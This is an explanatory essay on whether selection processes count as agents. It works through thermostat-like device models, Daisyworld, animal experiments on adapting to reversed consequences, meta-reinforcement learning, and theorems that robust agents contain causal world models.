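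Even if an evolving population is after offspring, its members may not be. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and an organism can use it without aiming at reproduction. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people find energy when food was scarce. It persists where sugar is cheap, even when eating a lot of it is harmful.

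A device with policy A keeps to its rule even when the rewired switch is likely to destroy it. A learning device is more flexible, but its goal can still differ from the population's. The table compares the earlier learner, which keeps whichever policy makes its surroundings milder, with the population of fixed devices:

| Lasting change | Mix of fixed devices | Policy of one learner |
|---|---|---|
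| "On" cools | Changes | Changes |
| "On" cools, and a lottery decides survival | Does not respond to the wiring | Changes |
| Only devices that perish leave copies | Changes | Stays the same |

The learner seeks mild temperatures even when they no longer help it survive, and it doesn't respond to changes in what leads to more copies. Temperature is the learner's utility, but it is only a means for the population, whose utility is the number of copies.

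Selection can produce this difference because it acts only on what organisms do in the conditions they meet. As long as mild temperatures reliably lead to more copies, a learner that seeks mild temperatures behaves the same as one that seeks copies, so selection on their behavior favors neither. The temperature-seeking learner may also be easier to build, since a device can sense the current temperature but cannot count its descendants.

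## Does selection by survival alone change controllers or only filter them?

The population of heating devices could keep adapting because its members left copies. In this case, they leave none. The original batch has 1,000 devices of each policy, and 90 per cent of the devices that survive one round follow policy A. If somebody rewires the switch before the round so that "on" cools, only 10 per cent of the survivors follow policy A, even though no device has changed its policy.

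### Causing and conditioning

Pick a device from the batch before the round. It follows policy A with probability 0.5, and rewiring the switch leaves that probability at 0.5. Suppose we then learn that the device survived the round. With the original wiring, the probability that it follows policy A becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and with the new wiring it becomes 0.1.

| Probability that a device follows policy A | "On" warms | "On" cools |
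|---|---|---|
| Any device in the batch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A device that survived | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first row describes causation, where the wiring has no effect on a device's policy. The second row comes from conditioning on survival, or looking only at the devices that survived. Survival depends on both the policy and the wiring, so among survivors each carries information about the other, even though neither affects the other.

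Looking only at survivors can be misleading. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin for each device to decide how to wire its switch. On average this gives 500 devices for each combination of policy and wiring. The survivors are 450 A devices whose switch warms, 50 A devices whose switch cools, 50 B devices whose switch warms and 450 B devices whose switch cools. Policy and wiring match in 90 per cent of survivors. Someone who saw only the survivors would have as much reason to conclude that the policies had changed how the coin fell as that the coin had changed the policies.

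### The policy of a survivor

An analyst can hide the conditioning on survival in the definition of a variable. Suppose one survivor is drawn at random after the round, and the analyst treats "the policy of the drawn survivor" as the mechanism of the switch. Rewiring lowers the probability that this policy is A from 0.9 to 0.1. For the cut check, the experimenter makes the later temperature independent of the switch. A and B devices then survive equally often, so the drawn survivor follows policy A with probability 0.5, whatever temperatures the devices need to survive. The policy variable has stopped responding, and the algorithms label the switch position a decision and survival its utility.

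By the same reasoning, a kitchen sieve would be an agent. A finer mesh lets through only smaller grains, so the size of a grain drawn from the bowl underneath depends on the mesh. If grains fell through regardless of size, changing the mesh would not affect the size of the drawn grain.

The definition gives some grounds for rejecting the variable. Algorithm 1 works with the probabilities that result from interventions, and none of these is conditional on an outcome such as survival. Kenton and colleagues also extend their requirement of definite measuring and setting procedures to mechanisms. Measuring a drawn survivor's policy is easy, since one can put the device in a cold room and then a hot one. Setting it to A could mean several things:

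- The experimenter could reprogram the drawn survivor after the round, which is too late to affect the temperature it survived.
- Reprogramming the whole batch before the round would work, but it would also change the number of survivors, to about 1,800 if all 2,000 devices follow A and 200 if they all follow B.
- Throwing away the surviving B devices before the draw would change which device somebody draws, but not the policy of any device.

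These procedures have different effects, so the variable is not well defined until the analyst chooses one of them. The variable also breaks the rule that no value of one variable may exclude a value of another, because a controller drawn from the survivors cannot have perished.

A small change to the example removes these problems. Suppose a room has a socket for one device. Its owner puts the batch through a trial round and plugs in a random survivor. The experimenter can easily measure the policy of the device in the socket, and can set it by plugging in a different device. Whichever device is in the socket affects the room's temperature from then on, and may or may not survive there.

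A device from the trial survives its first round in the room with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for an untested device. If the experimenter rewires the switches in both the trial and the room, the probability is still 0.82, because mostly B devices now pass the trial. Rewiring only the switch in the room lowers it to 0.18. If the switches have no effect on temperature in either place, the policy in the socket stops depending on which temperatures are safe. It therefore passes the cut check, and this time the variable satisfies the rules.

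The rules on variables therefore allow some selection processes that only filter controllers. The trial and the socket together count as an agent in the same sense as a thermostat together with its designers. The choice of device for the socket adapts by replacement, but no device in the batch learns, and the policy in the socket is fixed once the trial ends.

### What a sieve selects for

*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to explain what selection acts on. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top of a stack of platforms, and the holes in each platform are narrower than those in the one above. When somebody shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be the green ones, reach the bottom.

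Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains that selection *for* a trait is a causal notion, while selection *of* a trait is not. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, whereas selection of a trait means only that organisms with it do better on average than those without it. On Sober's account, for example, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size.

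The cut check makes much the same distinction. Suppose every A device has a blue case and every B device a red one. After the trial, the device in the socket is blue with probability 0.9 if "on" warms and 0.1 if "on" cools. If an analyst replaces the switch position in the graph with the colour, the colour responds to the wiring just as the policy did. But the colour affects nothing, so the experimenter has no effects to remove. The response therefore remains, and the colour fails the check.

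The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if two traits always occur together, only a mind that chooses between them or a law of nature could determine which one selection is for, and that natural selection has neither. Sober replies that Fodor concedes that the toy's structure settles the question for the toy, and that nature contains such mechanisms too. In the trial, an experimenter could settle it by swapping the devices' cases, because blue B devices would perish as often as red ones.

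### Why does this device have this policy?

Sober also argued that selection explains the make-up of a group but not the traits of its individual members. In one of his examples, which Luque retells, a class admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class reads that well, but not how Sam came to, which has to do with his father's help. Similarly, the trial explains why most of the surviving devices follow policy A, but this particular device follows it because of whatever happened in the factory.

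Karen Neander, another philosopher, disputed this from 1988 on. The dispute is about a narrow question, which Helgeson (2015) states carefully in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*. It is whether selection explains why a particular organism has a trait rather than lacking it. Sober argues that it does not, because if selection had favoured a different trait, different parents would have bred and that particular organism would never have existed. Selection may explain a different contrast, which is why this organism exists instead of another one without the trait.

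Sober's answer depends on what makes an organism the same individual in a history that went differently. Helgeson argues that Sober's opponents must answer this question too. If Helgeson had died in the night and a colleague, Charlotte, had arrived at work at 9.30, her arrival would not have counted as Helgeson's. Everyday judgements about who is who rely on continuity over time, which can't be used to identify organisms born after the two histories diverged.

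Without copying, this difficulty disappears, because every device exists before the round begins. It is the same device whether the switch warms or cools, and with the other wiring it would have had the same policy but a different chance of surviving. Sober's answer is therefore correct for selection by survival alone, whether or not it is correct for organisms.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, attacks a different step in Sober's argument, the assumption that a cause helps to explain why one thing happened rather than another only if changing that cause would have brought about the other. Birch gives the example of a dark moth whose parents carried a gene for dark colouring. Selection against pale moths was so strong that parents with the pale gene would have died before breeding. Changing the parents' genes would therefore have produced no moth rather than a pale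 one. By Sober's standard, the parents' genes would be irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to find the most plausible story in which the alternative happens and then ask what had to be different. For a surviving A device, the alternative might be that the same device is still running with policy B. In the most plausible story, the factory gave it policy B and the wiring makes "on" cool. The wiring therefore helps explain why the device is *still running* with A rather than B. But for the device simply to *have* policy B, only the factory's choice needs to change. Birch's criterion therefore lets selection explain more than Sober allows, without implying that the trial gave any device its policy.

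### What copying adds

Copying does not change individuals either. Luque describes a computer game that begins with one blue ball and one red ball. In each generation every blue ball makes two copies of itself and every red ball makes one, and no ball disappears or changes colour. After three generations there are 9 blue balls and 4 red ones, and by the seventh, when the screen is full, there are 547 and 53. The blue share has risen from half to 91 per cent without any filtering, which is why Luque rejects the sieve as a picture of natural selection.

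Copying adds new individuals whose traits depend on which earlier individuals did well. This matters most when one improvement builds on another, as in the cases central to Neander's argument that selection is creative. Suppose an improved policy, A+, can arise only through an error in copying policy A, and that this error happens once in a thousand copies. If a population makes 2,000 copies per round and only two come from A devices, an A+ device should appear about once in 500 rounds. If 1,980 come from A devices, about two should appear every round. How many copies come from A devices depends on whether "on" warms or cools. The effects of earlier devices' actions therefore influence which new policies appear, as well as which existing ones last.

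Survival alone can have a weaker version of this effect if devices sometimes change by accident, because devices that survive longer have more time to change. Suppose each A device that survives a round has one chance in a thousand of turning into an A+ device. With the original wiring, the devices in a batch of 1,000 A devices survive a combined 900 + 810 + 729 + … = 9,000 rounds, which gives about nine A+ devices. If "on" cools, the total is only about 111 rounds, which gives about 0.1 A+ devices on average. But the batch shrinks every round, so the original wiring yields about nine changes altogether, while the copying population produces about two per round for as long as it lasts.

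### Planets that persist

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has tried to apply selection by survival without reproduction to life on Earth as a whole. Doolittle was an early critic of the Gaia hypothesis but later became more sympathetic to it. *Darwinizing Gaia* accepts that Gaia does not reproduce and suggests three ways of extending evolutionary theory to cover it: counting differences in persistence as well as in reproduction, treating the relation between parts and wholes as a kind of reproduction, or building on Richard Dawkins's gene-centered view of evolution. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* pursues the first idea by treating life on Earth as a clade, a single branch of the tree of life.

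Doolittle argues that among many living planets that neither reproduce nor compete, those with features that help life to last will make up a growing share of the survivors, and the longer a planet lasts, the more such features it can acquire. The nine A+ devices illustrate how this could work. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that, without multiplication, selection can only shrink the population and cannot explain where new features come from. Doolittle largely concedes the point about origins and attributes new features to ordinary natural selection among genes and organisms. For example, microbes often pick up genes from unrelated microbes. This gene transfer probably spread because it benefits the viruses and other genetic elements that carry the genes, but it also helps microbial life adjust to drastic changes in the environment.

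In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) support research on Gaia but consider the simplest form of selection by survival little more than the anthropic principle. On that principle, we find the Earth habitable because otherwise we would not be here. This is the second row of the table, with planets in place of devices. They think selection by survival gains real explanatory power only if the things that persist also change. They also criticise Doolittle for neglecting the environment and the many mathematical models of Gaia, the best known being Daisyworld.

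Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published Daisyworld in 1983. It is an imaginary planet on which the only life is dark and white daisies. Dark daisies absorb 75 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground 50 per cent and white daisies 25 per cent. Dark daisies are therefore warmer than white ones, by 10°C in the standard version. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below about 5°C or above about 40°C, and both die at the same constant rate. Under a faint sun the dark daisies grow faster and warm the planet, and under a bright sun the white ones grow faster and cool it. Solving the standard equations for the settled state gives these values:

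| Brightness of the sun | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with both kinds | Area under dark daisies | Area under white daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 100% | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 120% | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 57% |

As the sun brightens, the bare planet warms by about 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by about 5.

This regulation comes from the daisies, which reproduce, and not from selection among planets, since there is only one. The mix of daisies does not aim at a mild planet either. Daisies spread according to how well they grow, and their effect on the planet is incidental. If an experimenter held the planet's average temperature at 15°C regardless of what grew there, dark daisies would take over, and at 30°C white ones would. The mix would still respond to the temperature even though it could no longer change it, just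 as the battery's current still responded when the experimenter clamped the voltage.

According to Arthur and Wilkinson, Doolittle considers the regulation in Daisyworld "baked in". They reply that the model was a parable, meant only to show that life and its environment could regulate themselves, and that later models rely less on convenient assumptions. For example, the rules in a 2007 model by Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton cover only how microbes reproduce and mutate, and nutrient recycling emerges from those rules.

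We can add survival-only selection to Daisyworld by imagining 3,000 planets, of which 1,000 have only dark daisies, 1,000 only white and 1,000 both. If every sun stays at 100 per cent brightness, all 3,000 planets keep their daisies. Suppose instead that every sun starts at 80 per cent and slowly brightens to 120 per cent. The white-only planets lose their daisies because they start at about 5°C or colder. The daisies on the dark-only planets do well at first, but they die out too, because by the end they would be at 46°C or hotter. Every planet that still has life then has both kinds of daisy and regulates its temperature, compared with a third of the planets at the start.

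The changing suns have filtered the planets, leaving living ones that are well suited to a brightening sun. On each surviving planet, the mix of daisies has changed through reproduction, but no planet has gained a colour of daisy because of what that colour does for the planet. The contest between nutrient cycles in the simulation by Boyle and colleagues is the same kind of filter.

### Trials within a single system

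Arthur and Wilkinson distinguish selection among many planets from "sequential selection", repeated trials within one system. In their proposal, a form of life that destabilises its environment causes extinctions, and what is left reorganises into something different. The cycle repeats until the planet reaches an arrangement that lasts. Planets are still not copied, but a single planet goes through the variants one after another.

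The heating device can do the same if failure is not final. Suppose that, instead of perishing, the device breaks down and restarts with a policy chosen by a coin toss. With the original wiring, a device with policy A breaks down in 10 per cent of rounds and restarts with policy B half the time, so it changes to B in 5 per cent of rounds. A device with policy B changes to A in 45 per cent of rounds. In the long run, the device spends 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent of its rounds on policy A. If somebody rewires the switch, it eventually spends 90 per cent of its rounds on policy B.

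This is the same 90 per cent as among the batch's survivors, but here it does not come from counting only survivors. The device is present in every round, and the rewiring changes how often it follows each policy. If the switch no longer affects the temperature, both policies break down equally often, so the device spends half its time on each, regardless of which temperatures cause breakdowns. It therefore passes the cut check by itself, although it has no memory of what worked and chooses each new policy blindly.

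A persistent planet could resemble either the filtered batch or the restarting device, depending on its past. Either kind would look stable by the time anyone observed it. Evidence of earlier collapses, each followed by a different arrangement of life, would favour the restarting device, but only if collapses usually left something alive to start again. If most collapses ended all life, the planets that still had life would again be a filtered sample.

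## Which selected controllers adapt by themselves when consequences change?

A heating device with policy A keeps its rule after somebody rewires its switch. Animals are also products of selection, but many can learn. Biologists have tested them with two kinds of change much like the rewiring, and an agent should respond to both. In some experiments, a movement came to have the opposite effect. In others, the movement kept the same effect, but the outcome lost its value.

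### Frogs and newts with rotated eyes

The psychobiologist Roger Sperry cut frogs' optic nerves where they cross and rejoined them so that each eye grew connections to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved on a frog's left, the frog struck at the matching point on its right. Sperry reported that the frogs kept making this error indefinitely and showed no sign of correcting it through experience. Rotating the eye in its socket produced other inversions that lasted just as long.

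This surgery changes how the frog's readings relate to the position of its prey, but not what its muscles do. It is as if the heating device's sensor had been altered to read "hot" in a cold room. A strike that used to catch the fly now misses it. A controller that adapted to consequences would change its rule, but Sperry's frogs did not change theirs.

In *Functional Polarization in Retinal Development and Its Reestablishment in Regenerating Retinae*, Stone repeated and extended the work with newts, testing 100 grafted eyes. Newts normally move towards a lure and snap at it. When Stone rotated an eye by 180 degrees, the newt searched for the lure in the opposite direction. Turning the eye back restored normal behaviour. This suggests that the newt's rule stayed the same throughout, as policy A does in a device whose switch somebody rewires and later restores.

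Stone also rotated the developing eyes of salamander embryos. The adult's vision was normal if the operation came early enough, but completely reversed if it came when the layers of the retina were starting to form. The correction after early rotation cannot have come from successful strikes, because an eye at that stage cannot see, so it does not show that the controller adapts to consequences while it is being made.

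Sperry describes a similar case in which Nancy Miner rotated a flap of skin on the trunk of frog larvae, so that back skin lay on the belly and belly skin on the back. The adult frogs scratched their bellies when tickled on the back. Sperry concluded that the type of skin determines how the nerves connect, whether or not the connection is useful. Development of this kind would fail the cut check, because it would happen the same way if scratching had no effect.

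Later work has qualified Sperry's conclusion. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, frogs can eventually correct the wiring between eye and brain and locate objects properly again. Tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus* can also realign the connections that combine the views of their two eyes after one eye has been rotated. A further experiment would be needed to show that these corrections depend on consequences, because a brain could realign two eyes by matching their signals even if the animal never caught anything.

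### Chicks and a retreating food cup

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) changed the surroundings of intact animals. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, each had to reach a food cup in a straight alley. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, and for the others, it moved half as far.

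If a chick in the second group walks 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moves 5 centimetres away and the gap shrinks by 5. If a chick in the first group does the same, the cup moves 20 centimetres away and the gap grows by 10. A chick in the first group can reach its food only by walking away from it, because the cup then follows at twice the chick's speed.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a limit of one minute per trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved, while for the other half, the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with the cup.

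| What moved with the chick | Half as far (normal direction) | Twice as far (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The control chicks coped easily with an unfamiliar moving cup, so that was not the main problem. The chicks in the reversed condition kept chasing the cup away. When Hershberger switched the tracking off on the last day, all four groups succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, so a hundred trials with reversed effects had not changed the ordinary rule for approaching food.

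Some chicks found partial solutions. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat. With more practice they began to turn too early and chased the cup away again, so their success rate rose and then fell. Among the chicks whose whole surroundings moved, Chick No. 3 did much better than the rest, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It held its head high, ignored the cup and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of it. But whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others.

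Hershberger concluded that the chicks had reorganised their task and not themselves. Under the causal test, whether the chicks themselves changed depends on which policy the experimenter measures. Chick No. 3 kept the same rule for responding to a visible cup, but its rule for getting from the starting point to the food changed to a much better one.

In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed newly hatched chicks so that they never approached or touched food themselves. They then used omission training, in which a response cancels the reward. The chicks still approached a lighted key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it, but they hardly did so if the key's light was unrelated to food. Their behaviour therefore depended on what the light predicted, although approaching it had never brought them anything.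 If Hershberger's chicks ran to the cup for the same reason, we would not expect reversing the effect of running to stop them.

### Flies that learn to steer backwards

Fruit flies did better than chicks on a similar test. *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila* (Heisenberg, Wolf and Brembs) reviews experiments in which a fly hangs from a meter that measures the force of its attempted turns. The fly cannot turn, but when it tries, a motor rotates the scenery the other way, which is what the fly would see if it had turned. One cylinder around the fly carries a fine texture and another carries a single black stripe, and flies tend to steer towards the stripe.

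The experimenters then inverted the connection between the flies' turns and the stripe's movement, so that turns that used to bring the stripe to the front pushed it to the back. At first, each attempted correction sped the stripe further backwards. The flies dealt with this in different ways and took different amounts of time, but within 45 minutes every fly could bring the stripe to the front and hold it there.

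The same flies can learn connections between their movements and what they see that their ancestors probably never encountered. An experimenter can put the rotation of the scenery under the control of the fly's legs, its abdomen or the thrust of its wings, and the fly still learns to steady the view. Selection has left flies with some expectations, though, and they seem to try turning first when the view rotates. When the experimenters switch control from thrust to turning force, the fly regains control in under 200 milliseconds, but the opposite switch takes it several seconds.

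Some mutant flies lack most of the brain region that processes vision. They can detect how much the scenery moves but do not show the normal turning response to its direction. They steady the view equally well whether the connection between their turning and the scenery's motion is normal or inverted. Heisenberg and colleagues explain this with a simple rule: continue whatever reduces the deviation from the desired state, and drop whatever increases it. A fly that follows this rule doesn't need to know in advance which way its turning will move the scenery.

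A related experiment on the flies comes close to a cut check. A beam of heat came on whenever a fly steered towards certain patterns, and the fly learned to avoid them. The experimenters recorded the sequence of patterns and heat and played it back to a second fly, whose movements had no effect. The second fly learned considerably less from the same sights and temperatures, so control over the heat mattered. It did still learn something, but this does not clearly count against the flies, because an association learned without control can be useful once control returns.

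The inverted-stripe result may be harder to obtain in other conditions. *dissecting fly course control* (Brembs, 2013) describes a visit to Axel Borst's laboratory, where researchers were trying a similar experiment with walking flies. The flies had trouble even stopping the stripe from rotating. Brembs thought that walking flies might be unsuitable for this kind of experiment, or that the researchers had not yet found the right settings.

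### Rats and changes in value

The experiments so far changed the effects of behaviour. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed the value of the outcome instead. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats refused to eat that food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

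Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free one. No food arrived during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. The mutant flies' rule of trying and dropping behaviours could not do this, because it drops a behaviour only after that behaviour has failed.

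The effect of devaluing the food depends on how much the rats have practised. Adams (1982) found that it reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. With enough practice, pressing became a habit that no longer depended on the food's value. The same animal can therefore be flexible in one behaviour and nearly fixed in another. A practised rat would presumably still learn to stop pressing if it kept receiving food that made it ill.

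Balleine and Dickinson (1998), in *Goal-Directed Instrumental Action*, discuss a third kind of change, in which the experimenter supplies food just as often when the rat doesn't press. Food still often follows a press, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, and rats press less. Balleine and Dickinson also report preliminary evidence from rats with brain damage that learning what an action does and learning what a food is worth depend on different parts of the brain.

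Giving food regardless of pressing resembles the cut in the causal test, because it makes the outcome independent of the action. But a drop in pressing is a response to the cut itself. To complete the check, the experimenter would also have to devalue the food while it is still free. An agent should not change its pressing in response to that devaluation.

| Experiment | What changed | Did behaviour adjust? |
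|---|---|---|
| Frogs and newts with rotated eyes | How readings relate to the world | Not in Sperry's and Stone's tests |
| Chicks with a reversed cup | Effect of walking | Mostly not |
| Flies with an inverted stripe | Effect of turning | Yes, within 45 minutes |
| Rats after 100 rewarded presses | Value of the food | Yes |
| Rats after 500 rewarded presses | Value of the food | No |
| Rats given free food | Effect of pressing | Yes |

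### When selection produces learners

A fixed rule works from the start of life, while a learner has to gather evidence and may misread it. Selection should therefore favour learning only under certain patterns of change.

Suppose the wiring of the heating devices can change between generations but not within one, and "on" warms in 90 per cent of generations. Before its one dangerous round, each device has a safe trial that indicates how its switch works. In 80 per cent of generations, the trial is accurate for every device. Policy A is right in 90 per cent of generations and a learner that follows the trial is right in 80 per cent, so selection favours policy A in the long run. If "on" warms in only half of the generations, policy A is right half the time and selection favours the learner.

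Success over many generations depends on the product of the survival rates, because a bad generation shrinks the whole population left by earlier ones. In the first case, the typical survival rate per generation is about 0.72 for policy A (0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1) and about 0.58 for the learner (0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2).

This comparison changes if the trial misleads devices separately. If 20 per cent of learners are misled in every generation, their survival rate is always 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The learners now beat policy A's 0.72, although they are wrong twice as often, because their mistakes are spread out while policy A's affect every device at once.

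Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference*, tested the two factors in this calculation by varying how predictable the best action was and how reliable experience was for fruit flies over 30 generations. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. A changing environment therefore doesn't always favour learning, because change can also make past experience unreliable.

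In an earlier experiment, Mery and Kawecki (2002, *Experimental Evolution of Learning Ability in Fruit Flies*) let flies choose where to lay their eggs. One of the foods at first contained quinine, which is bitter. Flies that still avoided this food several hours after the quinine was gone left more offspring. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations were clearly better at this than at the start. After 51 generations, Mery and Kawecki attributed the change to both faster learning and better memory. The flies also did better with foods that had not been used in the selection, so selection had not simply given them a dislike of one food.

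Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from the populations selected for better learning competed less well when food was scarce. Where a fixed rule works well enough, such drawbacks of learning can keep selection from producing a learner.

Some philosophers would give learning a larger role than the causal test does. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control its behaviour and can acquire that control only by learning, so nobody is an agent at birth. Räz develops the argument with a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn what the arrows mean. The designers gradually give the program control as it learns.

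A defender whose designers had built in the meaning of the arrows would play as well as the learning program, but by Räz's standard it would have no control of its own. Under the causal test, this defender is also not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if the meaning of the arrows changed. If the learning program stops learning after it has mastered the game, it still meets Räz's condition, because its rule came from its own experience, but it fails the causal test because it can no longer adapt. Meeting Räz's condition does not show that the program is an agent, since Räz presents learning as necessary for agency, not sufficient.

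### Networks that adapt with frozen weights

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A network with frozen weights can still adapt if it receives its own history as input.

Suppose a designer trains a network to control the heating switch in many rooms. Switching to "on" warms half of the rooms and cools the other half. Each episode lasts ten rounds in one room, and in every round the network receives the current temperature and all earlier temperatures and switch positions. In the first round it has no information about the wiring, so it is right half the time. The resulting temperature change reveals the wiring, so a good network is right in all nine remaining rounds. Its success rate is (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a network that receives only the current temperature. Training therefore favours networks that use their history,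 just as selection favoured flies that remembered the quinine.

This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning process produces another. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, gave a network its previous action and reward as inputs and trained it on families of related problems. With its weights fixed, the network then explored new problems of the same kind and settled on the better options. Large language models have a related ability, in-context learning, which lets them pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt.

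Training determines which changes such a network can handle. Suppose the evidence from each round now points the wrong way one time in ten. If the wiring never changed during a training episode, the best strategy is to count all past rounds equally. After five rounds that all indicate that "on" warms, the odds that it does are 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If the switch is then rewired, the network needs five rounds of contrary evidence just to bring the odds back to even. A network whose training included rewiring in the middle of episodes would give less weight to old evidence and recover sooner.

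The network described above will adapt to new wiring, but not to a change in what its designers value. If they start to want cold rooms, it will still keep the room mild, because its inputs contain only temperatures and switch positions. A network that also receives its reward as an input, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, could in principle adapt to both changes. A language model could too, if its user explained the new goal in the prompt.

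### Low regret and causal models

The rats in the devaluation experiment seem to have known what pressing the lever produced, but the mutant flies did not need such knowledge to handle an inverted connection. It is therefore not obvious whether a controller must contain a model of cause and effect to adapt well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that it must contain one if it adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes.

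They give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. In the records, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers are a sign of illness. A new patient takes them all the time because of recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only the correlation may misdiagnose this patient. It would do better with a model in which symptoms cause people to take painkillers and this patient takes them for different reasons.

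The theorem concerns an agent's regret, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by adding noise to it. If an agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable, an outsider who knows its policy for each intervention can reconstruct an approximate causal model, including both the causal graph and its probabilities. The reconstruction becomes exact as regret goes to zero.

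A simplified case shows how a policy can reveal a probability. Let 20 per cent of people have a disease, and let the assistant guess whether an unseen person is ill, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The best guess is "healthy". The experimenter now gives the disease to a random fraction *m* of people and informs the assistant. The share of people who are ill becomes

*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*),

which reaches one half at *m* = 0.375. A perfect assistant changes its guess at exactly that point. An experimenter who observes the change can solve the equation backwards and recover the original 20 per cent.

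An assistant with a little regret may change its guess too early or too late. If its expected reward is never more than 0.02 below the best possible, the share of people who are ill must be between 49 and 51 per cent when it switches. The experimenter's estimate of the original rate will then be between about 18.4 and 21.6 per cent. The experimenter can work out the rest of the model by repeating such experiments with other variables. For example, if changing who takes painkillers does not alter how many people are ill, a good assistant will treat that change differently from a change in the disease itself.

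The conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under all the interventions and know which one has taken place. The interventions must also differ enough that no single decision is best under all of them. In the main theorem, the decision cannot affect the other variables on which the reward depends. A diagnosis meets this condition because it affects only the reward, but the heating device does not, because its switch affects the later temperature. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the reversed actions in the animal experiments.

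### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and others, deals with actions that change the agent's surroundings. It assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The paper proves that if such an agent is given many different goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state, and does reasonably well at all of them, its policy must contain an accurate model of what each action does.

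The proof relies on goals whose best first move depends on a probability. The mouse on ice, which keeps its footing with probability 0.75, can illustrate the idea. Imagine a cleverer mouse that can pursue goals set by the experimenter. It will go right 100 times, and beforehand it must pick one of two goals:

- end up on the right at most *k* times;
- end up on the right more than *k* times.

A capable mouse picks "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 75 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above it. From the point where it switches, the experimenter can infer that the mouse keeps its footing on the ice about 75 per cent of the time. A less capable mouse may choose badly near 75, where the two goals are about equally easy, but if it chooses badly far from 75, it nearly always fails. At *k* = 65, for example, "at most *k*" succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time.

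Longer tasks give better estimates. With 10,000 trips instead of 100, the range in which a bad choice does little harm, measured as a share of all trips, is about a tenth as wide. This matches the general result that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals of depth *n*, where depth measures how much planning a goal requires.

The 2025 proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its policy involves no chance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information for an outsider to compute a model.

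These results address a different problem from the causal test, which involves changing the environment to find out what a policy is for. The 2025 theorem shows how to infer the way the environment works from an agent's policy when the agent's goals are known.

### Where the model has to be

A device can pass the causal test with far less knowledge than these theorems require. To change from policy A to policy B after a rewiring, it needs only one piece of information, whether "on" warms or cools. Even the sluggish mouse passed, despite its poor choices. One successful reversal therefore doesn't show that a device has a detailed causal model.

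A controller that passes in many different circumstances, and does nearly as well as possible in each, is a better candidate. But the theorems do not establish where its model comes from. In the evolving population of heating devices, no device contains any information about switches. The environment supplies the necessary information by eliminating devices with the wrong rule. Likewise, a network that designers retrain after every change may perform well after each one, even though between retrainings it contains only what it needs for its current surroundings.

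Richens and Everitt make a related point about transfer learning, in which a system trained in one setting adapts to another using a little new data. Their theorem implies that the original and new data together determine the causal model, but the original data alone may not be enough.

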